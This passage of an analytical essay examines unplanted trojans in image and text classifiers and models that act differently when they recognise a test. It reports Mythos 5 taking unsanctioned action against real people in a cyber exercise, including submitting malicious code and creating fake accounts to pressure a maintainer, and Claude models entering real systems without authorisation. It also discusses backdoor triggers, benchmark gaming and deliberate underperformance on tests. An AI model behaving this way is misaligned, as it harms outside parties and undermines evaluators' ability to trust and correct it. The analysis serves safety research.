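To look for such weaknesses, they trained a transformer on a collection of over a million satellite pictures in about 60 classes. It classified 67% of test pictures correctly. They then checked whether its errors on each class depended on the longitude, the cloud cover, the month or the time of day. For each of these, they split the pictures into two groups with error rates p and p′ and computed

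z = (p − p′) / √(p\*(1 − p\*)(1/n + 1/n′))

Here n and n′ are the sizes of the two groups and p\* is their combined error rate. A z far from zero means chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. For military facilities, z was −14.3 for pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning compared with the rest, and −15.5 for pictures taken at longitudes from about 30 to 60 degrees east.

A large z doesn't necessarily mean a large difference. Error rates of 20% and 30% give a z of −16.3 with 10,000 pictures in each group, but only −1.6 with 100. The method also assumes that the time and place of a picture are independent of each other and of the type of facility, which is doubtful. Military bases in one region may also be easier to recognise, and then the network need not be using the longitude at all. Reese and colleagues call the analysis exploratory.

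Mislabelled pictures are another possible source of unplanted conditions. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched public photo collections for objects that often appear beside other objects, such as jeans, doormats and chain-link fences. They wanted ready-made photographs of physical triggers, and planted the trojans themselves by giving those photographs false labels. Despite the title, they did not search ordinary networks for trojans.

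With 20% of the training pictures relabelled, the network gave the target label 68% of the time when the trigger object was present. Its clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% for a network trained without the false labels. The network trained without false labels never gave the target label when the trigger object was present. This supports the objection, because the object had no such effect until someone changed the labels. But the result doesn't test for shortcuts, because the researchers chose clean pictures without the trigger object.

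Careless labelling could have the same effect as an attack if the mistakes tended to occur when a particular object was present. If labellers often filed pictures of dogs on doormats under "loafer", for example, a network could learn to do the same without anyone intending it. Such a trojan might be hard to find. Neural Cleanse identified the target label in only 16% of Wenger and colleagues' networks. Outlier scores picked out about 65% of the mislabelled pictures, but removing those and retraining lowered the trojan's success by only 4% on average.

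### Patterns that force a label on a clean network

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* reports a direct search for natural trojans. The researchers downloaded 56 networks trained in the usual way: 40 image classifiers, 14 text classifiers and two that analyse computer programs. They looked for fixed changes to the input that make an accurate network give one chosen label to most inputs, without changing what a person would recognise. They found 315 such changes, with at least one in every network. The best of three existing detectors found 65.

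In one ImageNet classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture made the model give the chosen label to 93.82% of 50,000 test pictures. A planted trigger shown for comparison covered 4.6%. In a classifier of film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the model's label from positive to negative for 90% of the test reviews.

The search copied the forms of known planted triggers. The table gives some of the average success rates on 20 CIFAR-10 classifiers.

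| Form of trigger | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Half of another picture | 99.95 |
| Patch | 88.31 |
| Faint blended pattern | 86.39 |
| Colour filter | 67.99 |
| Warping | 31.50 |

These figures are somewhat high because the researchers tried five or six target labels on each network and reported the best result. They also measured success on the whole test set, a tenth of which already belongs to the target class, so a pattern with no effect would score about 10%. The top row is weak evidence of a hidden condition, since "aeroplane" is a reasonable label for a picture that is half aeroplane.

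Warping had the lowest success rate, and the paper concludes that ordinary networks have no natural warping trojans. Attackers have planted warping trojans that work reliably, so poisoning can make a network learn conditions that it apparently doesn't learn in ordinary training.

Researchers also use "universal adversarial patch" for a patch computed to force one label on almost any picture. Such a patch meets the definition of a natural trojan, so the two terms mean the same thing for patches. The paper instead distinguishes natural trojans from universal adversarial perturbations, which are faint patterns over the whole picture that cause errors without targeting a particular label. A natural trojan has a target label, and its trigger can be plainly visible.

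The three-weight classifier can be extended to show how a network might respond so strongly to a pattern it has never seen. Suppose it has 1,000 unused numbers instead of one, and each has a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 left over from its random starting point. A pattern that shifts every unused number by 0.1, in the direction of its weight, adds

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10

to the score, as much as the planted trigger did. If the directions of the shifts were random, most of their effects would cancel, and the score would typically change by about 0.3. A search can therefore find a powerful pattern in a network where an arbitrary sticker would do almost nothing.

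If natural trojans came from leftover random weights, which differ from one network to the next, a pattern computed for one network should fail on another. The researchers tested this by constructing patterns that worked on three networks and trying them on five others with different architectures. Most still worked more than 70% of the time, though one kind of whole-picture pattern worked on about half the pictures in the networks where it did worst. This suggests that the networks learned the weakness from their shared training data, much as they learn shortcuts, and the researchers suspect that they all rely on similar misleading features.

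Removing the neurons that are inactive on clean pictures, a repair that had eliminated many planted trojans, hardly affected the natural ones, as we would expect if natural triggers work through features the network also needs for ordinary pictures. Retraining one network on the patterns cut the success rate of natural patches from 94.99% to 26.93%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 93.07% to 91.04%.

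A natural trojan is therefore probably not a separate rule, like the one in the third weight of the poisoned classifier. It seems to push ordinary features to an extreme that no real picture reaches. The paper argues that this difference doesn't matter for security, because an attacker can exploit either kind of trojan. The difference matters more for the objection, which is about whether training creates hidden rules on its own.

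### Natural trojans among TrojAI's clean networks

TrojAI's researchers became interested in natural trojans because these trojans might explain false alarms. They re-examined the clean networks from the first 12 rounds, both text networks and image classifiers, using each team's best detector. Reese and colleagues called a clean network a "natural vulnerability candidate" if at least half of these detectors misclassified it as trojaned.

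About 7% of the clean networks (126 of 1,730) were candidates. The share ranged from 1% to 14% across rounds. The highest count was 36 of 252, in the fifth round.

The researchers then checked whether the candidates had anything in common. For each setting, such as the architecture or the training data, they compared the candidates with 10,000 random groups of the same number of clean networks. Candidates tended to have had more adversarial training, and half of those in the fifth round came from one of 11 datasets. But the trends did not hold in every round, and many networks with the same settings caused no false alarms. Because the researchers tested each setting separately at the 95% level, about one in 20 would appear significant by chance.

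Agreement among detectors is also weak evidence of a real vulnerability, because several teams used similar methods and could make the same mistake. Reese and colleagues say further work would have to establish whether the candidates have natural vulnerabilities at all.

In a second experiment, they looked for actual weaknesses in traffic-sign classifiers from the last image-classification round. For each network, a program computed patches of the same form as the planted triggers, covering 5% to 15% of the sign. They wanted to see whether clean networks had patches that worked as well as a planted trigger.

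In the trojaned networks, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. Among patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a class with a planted trigger, 73% produced the label the attacker had chosen. Apart from such rediscoveries, clean and trojaned networks were about equally vulnerable. None of the remaining small patches appears to have worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked close to 100% of the time.

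The patch's content mattered a great deal. Small patches of random noise or an unrelated sign almost always had success rates below 10%, although plain black ones sometimes did better. This fits the extended classifier, in which the small weights add up only for a computed pattern.

Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack". The high success rates on downloaded networks don't necessarily contradict this. NIST had trained its sign classifiers to resist adversarial examples, and the patches tested on them were limited to one place and size. A network without that training may be considerably easier to exploit. But in both sets of experiments, the researchers had to search for the trigger, and no clean network they tested switched its answer for an everyday object as reliably as the trojaned networks did for a yellow square.

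### Unplanted triggers in language models

There is much less evidence about natural trojans in large language models. Reese and colleagues found very few earlier studies, and their own chapter on the subject analyses planted trojans instead. They hoped the method would later help with natural ones.

In one comparison, researchers measured how much attention three versions of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model paid to trigger words. One version was clean, and the other two had trojans that made them answer condescendingly when a prompt contained a trigger, which was "thick" for one model and "seriously" for the other. Across five prompts for each word, each trojaned model paid more attention to its own trigger than the other two models did.

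The comparison is well designed, because the model with the other trigger serves as an additional control. But the researchers knew which word to examine, which nobody would know for an unplanted trojan. A model may also have good reasons to pay attention to a word that changes the meaning of a sentence. The chapter therefore reports no trojan that arose on its own.

The film-review classifier that responded to "tomatoes" is closer to an unplanted trigger in text. The researchers who found it could flip more than 80% of verdicts with ten words or fewer in each of the 14 ordinary text classifiers they tested. But those networks only assign labels, and a pattern that flips a label is very different from a condition that changes what an agent does over many steps.

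### When a model takes a situation for a test

It would be more worrying if a chatbot or agent behaved differently when it classified a situation as a test. A model could learn to do this without anyone planting the condition, because training and testing environments share features, such as artificial tasks and fictional companies, that a capable model may recognise.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into a related problem in July 2026 during a hacking exercise in which agents with internet access had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If both counts cover the same exercise, the other models did so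 once in 79 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and reran it. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

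If the model's belief that it was in a simulation worked like a trigger, removing that belief should have stopped the attacks. In one replay, researchers told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and AISI (2026) reports that the attack rate did not fall. The reasoning about simulation may therefore accompany the attacks without causing them. Or the model may not have believed the message, which was false because the replay was a simulation.

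Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. The attack rates alone can't show which explanation is right, since either could lower them. Better training should also reduce attacks outside tests, while awareness of the test might not, so researchers would need a scenario that the newer models believe is real.

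A simulated test will make a model look more alarming than it would be in real use if the model behaves worse when it classifies a situation as unreal, and too reassuring if the model behaves better when it detects a test.

In four earlier incidents, the mistaken belief came from the testers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how they told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The models gained unauthorised access to real systems. If the models would have stopped on learning that the systems were real, the false description in effect served as a trigger.

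Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as severe. Most of those 481 million transcripts did not combine a hacking task with accidental internet access, so four in 481 million is not a failure rate.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, an evaluator might dismiss the cases in which a false belief could lead to real harm.

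### Steep or gradual

The replays compared a few versions of a scenario. To find out how sharp a condition is, researchers would have to remove the signs of a test one at a time and measure the rate of harmful actions at each step, much as Chen and colleagues varied the strength of the coloured dots on the faces they tested.

An invented example shows why the shape of the curve matters. Let b be the probability that a model gives to being in a test, and suppose it acts harmfully in 5% of runs when b is zero. If the rate falls steadily as b rises,

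harmful rate = 5% × (1 − b)

then a test that the model considers 90% likely to be a test still produces harmful actions in 0.5% of runs. A developer who ran it 1,000 times would expect to see about five. If instead the rate stays at 5% until b reaches 0.5 and then drops to zero, the developer would see none.

With the gradual curve, making the test slightly more realistic would cause more failures and so warn the developer what to expect in use. With the steep curve, every scenario with b above 0.5 would give the same perfect result. As with image triggers, an average over many runs could hide the difference.

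### Can a safety case rely on a margin?

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. For a bridge, part of that argument can be a safety margin. Engineers load the bridge with more weight than it will have to carry, measure how far it bends, and infer that it will hold under ordinary traffic. This inference assumes that damage grows with the load and can be seen before the bridge collapses.

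Trojans show that the same reasoning can fail for neural networks. The digit network with the all-to-all trojan classified ordinary digits as well as a clean network did, but adding one bright pixel changed almost every answer. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini raised the same problem with stress tests of software.

Even if trojans are rare, a safety case can't conclude that a model will behave well in use only because it behaved well under difficult tests. A trojaned network can pass the tests and still fail in use, so the conclusion also requires the premise that this particular network has no hidden condition. The same tests can't establish that premise, since a trojaned network would pass them too.

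A defender of margins can reply that engineering never relies on logical certainty. Bridges can also have hidden cracks, and engineers accept that risk because they know how often cracks occur and what signs they leave. The results on image networks give this reply some support. Reese and colleagues found unplanted patches less reliable than planted triggers. Shortcuts cause errors on ordinary pictures, and a tester can find those errors by checking the right group of pictures. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about a fifth of its runs in the AISI exercise, and its written reasoning contained bad arguments that a monitor could flag.

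Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also relies partly on continuity. It cites the company's experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. That experience is evidence about current models if failures grow gradually from one model to the next.

But the known failures are a biased sample, because a failure that left no traces would be missing from the record. Unplanted failures might look mostly gradual because gradual ones are easier to find. Natural trojans partly illustrate this, since most went unnoticed until researchers built a search for each form of trigger. Grosse and colleagues also showed, with patterns they found in clean networks, that an unplanted weakness need not be fragile.

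Training can make the bias worse. Developers usually train a model further on the failures they find, which removes the visible failures first. Adversarial training did this to the sleeper agents. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks the companies report. If it has, the developers have rewarded a hidden condition that none of them planned.

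Suppose that the third number in the three-weight classifier records whether a situation looks real, and that it is zero throughout training because every training situation looks artificial. Training then leaves the third weight unchanged, so good behaviour in training doesn't limit what the model does when the number isn't zero. Training also doesn't push the weight towards harmful behaviour. Something else would have to favour such behaviour, for example a reward for finishing a task by any means when the developer had penalised harmful means only in recognisable tests.

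Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem in the same report. It lists as limitations that models' propensities may change suddenly with scale, that awareness of evaluations may be more common than the company believes, and that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. A developer who relies on a margin would therefore need evidence that behaviour changes gradually between the tests and actual use, which repeating the same tests more often would not provide.

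### How METR weighs evidence from tests

Anthropic's report considers pervasive misalignment separately from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some situations. It claims that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". For context-dependent misalignment, it claims that the expected harm is low, which could be true even if a model had such a hidden condition. That argument also relies on monitoring and other safeguards to limit the damage.

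A large set of tests should reveal a tendency that affects most situations, unless the model conceals it, but not a condition that never occurs in the tests. It is reasonable to claim that expected harm is low if the condition is rare in use and each failure does limited harm. That claim is harder to defend if a single failure could be catastrophic, because the estimate then depends heavily on a small probability that the tests can't measure.

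METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed this part of Anthropic's argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

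They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples left out of the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight". They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not test the models themselves. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but METR states that there were no redactions and that it changed none of its conclusions during the publication review.

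An argument from limited capabilities avoids much of the problem with hidden conditions. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic attack, no trigger will make it succeed, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the triggers. But the argument weakens as models become more capable, even if their dispositions don't change.

It also assumes that models perform as well as they can on capability tests. A model that deliberately did badly whenever it recognised such a test would also have a hidden condition, one that affects its capability scores. In its report, Anthropic addresses this by arguing that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but it acknowledges as a limitation that these capabilities might be stronger than it believes.
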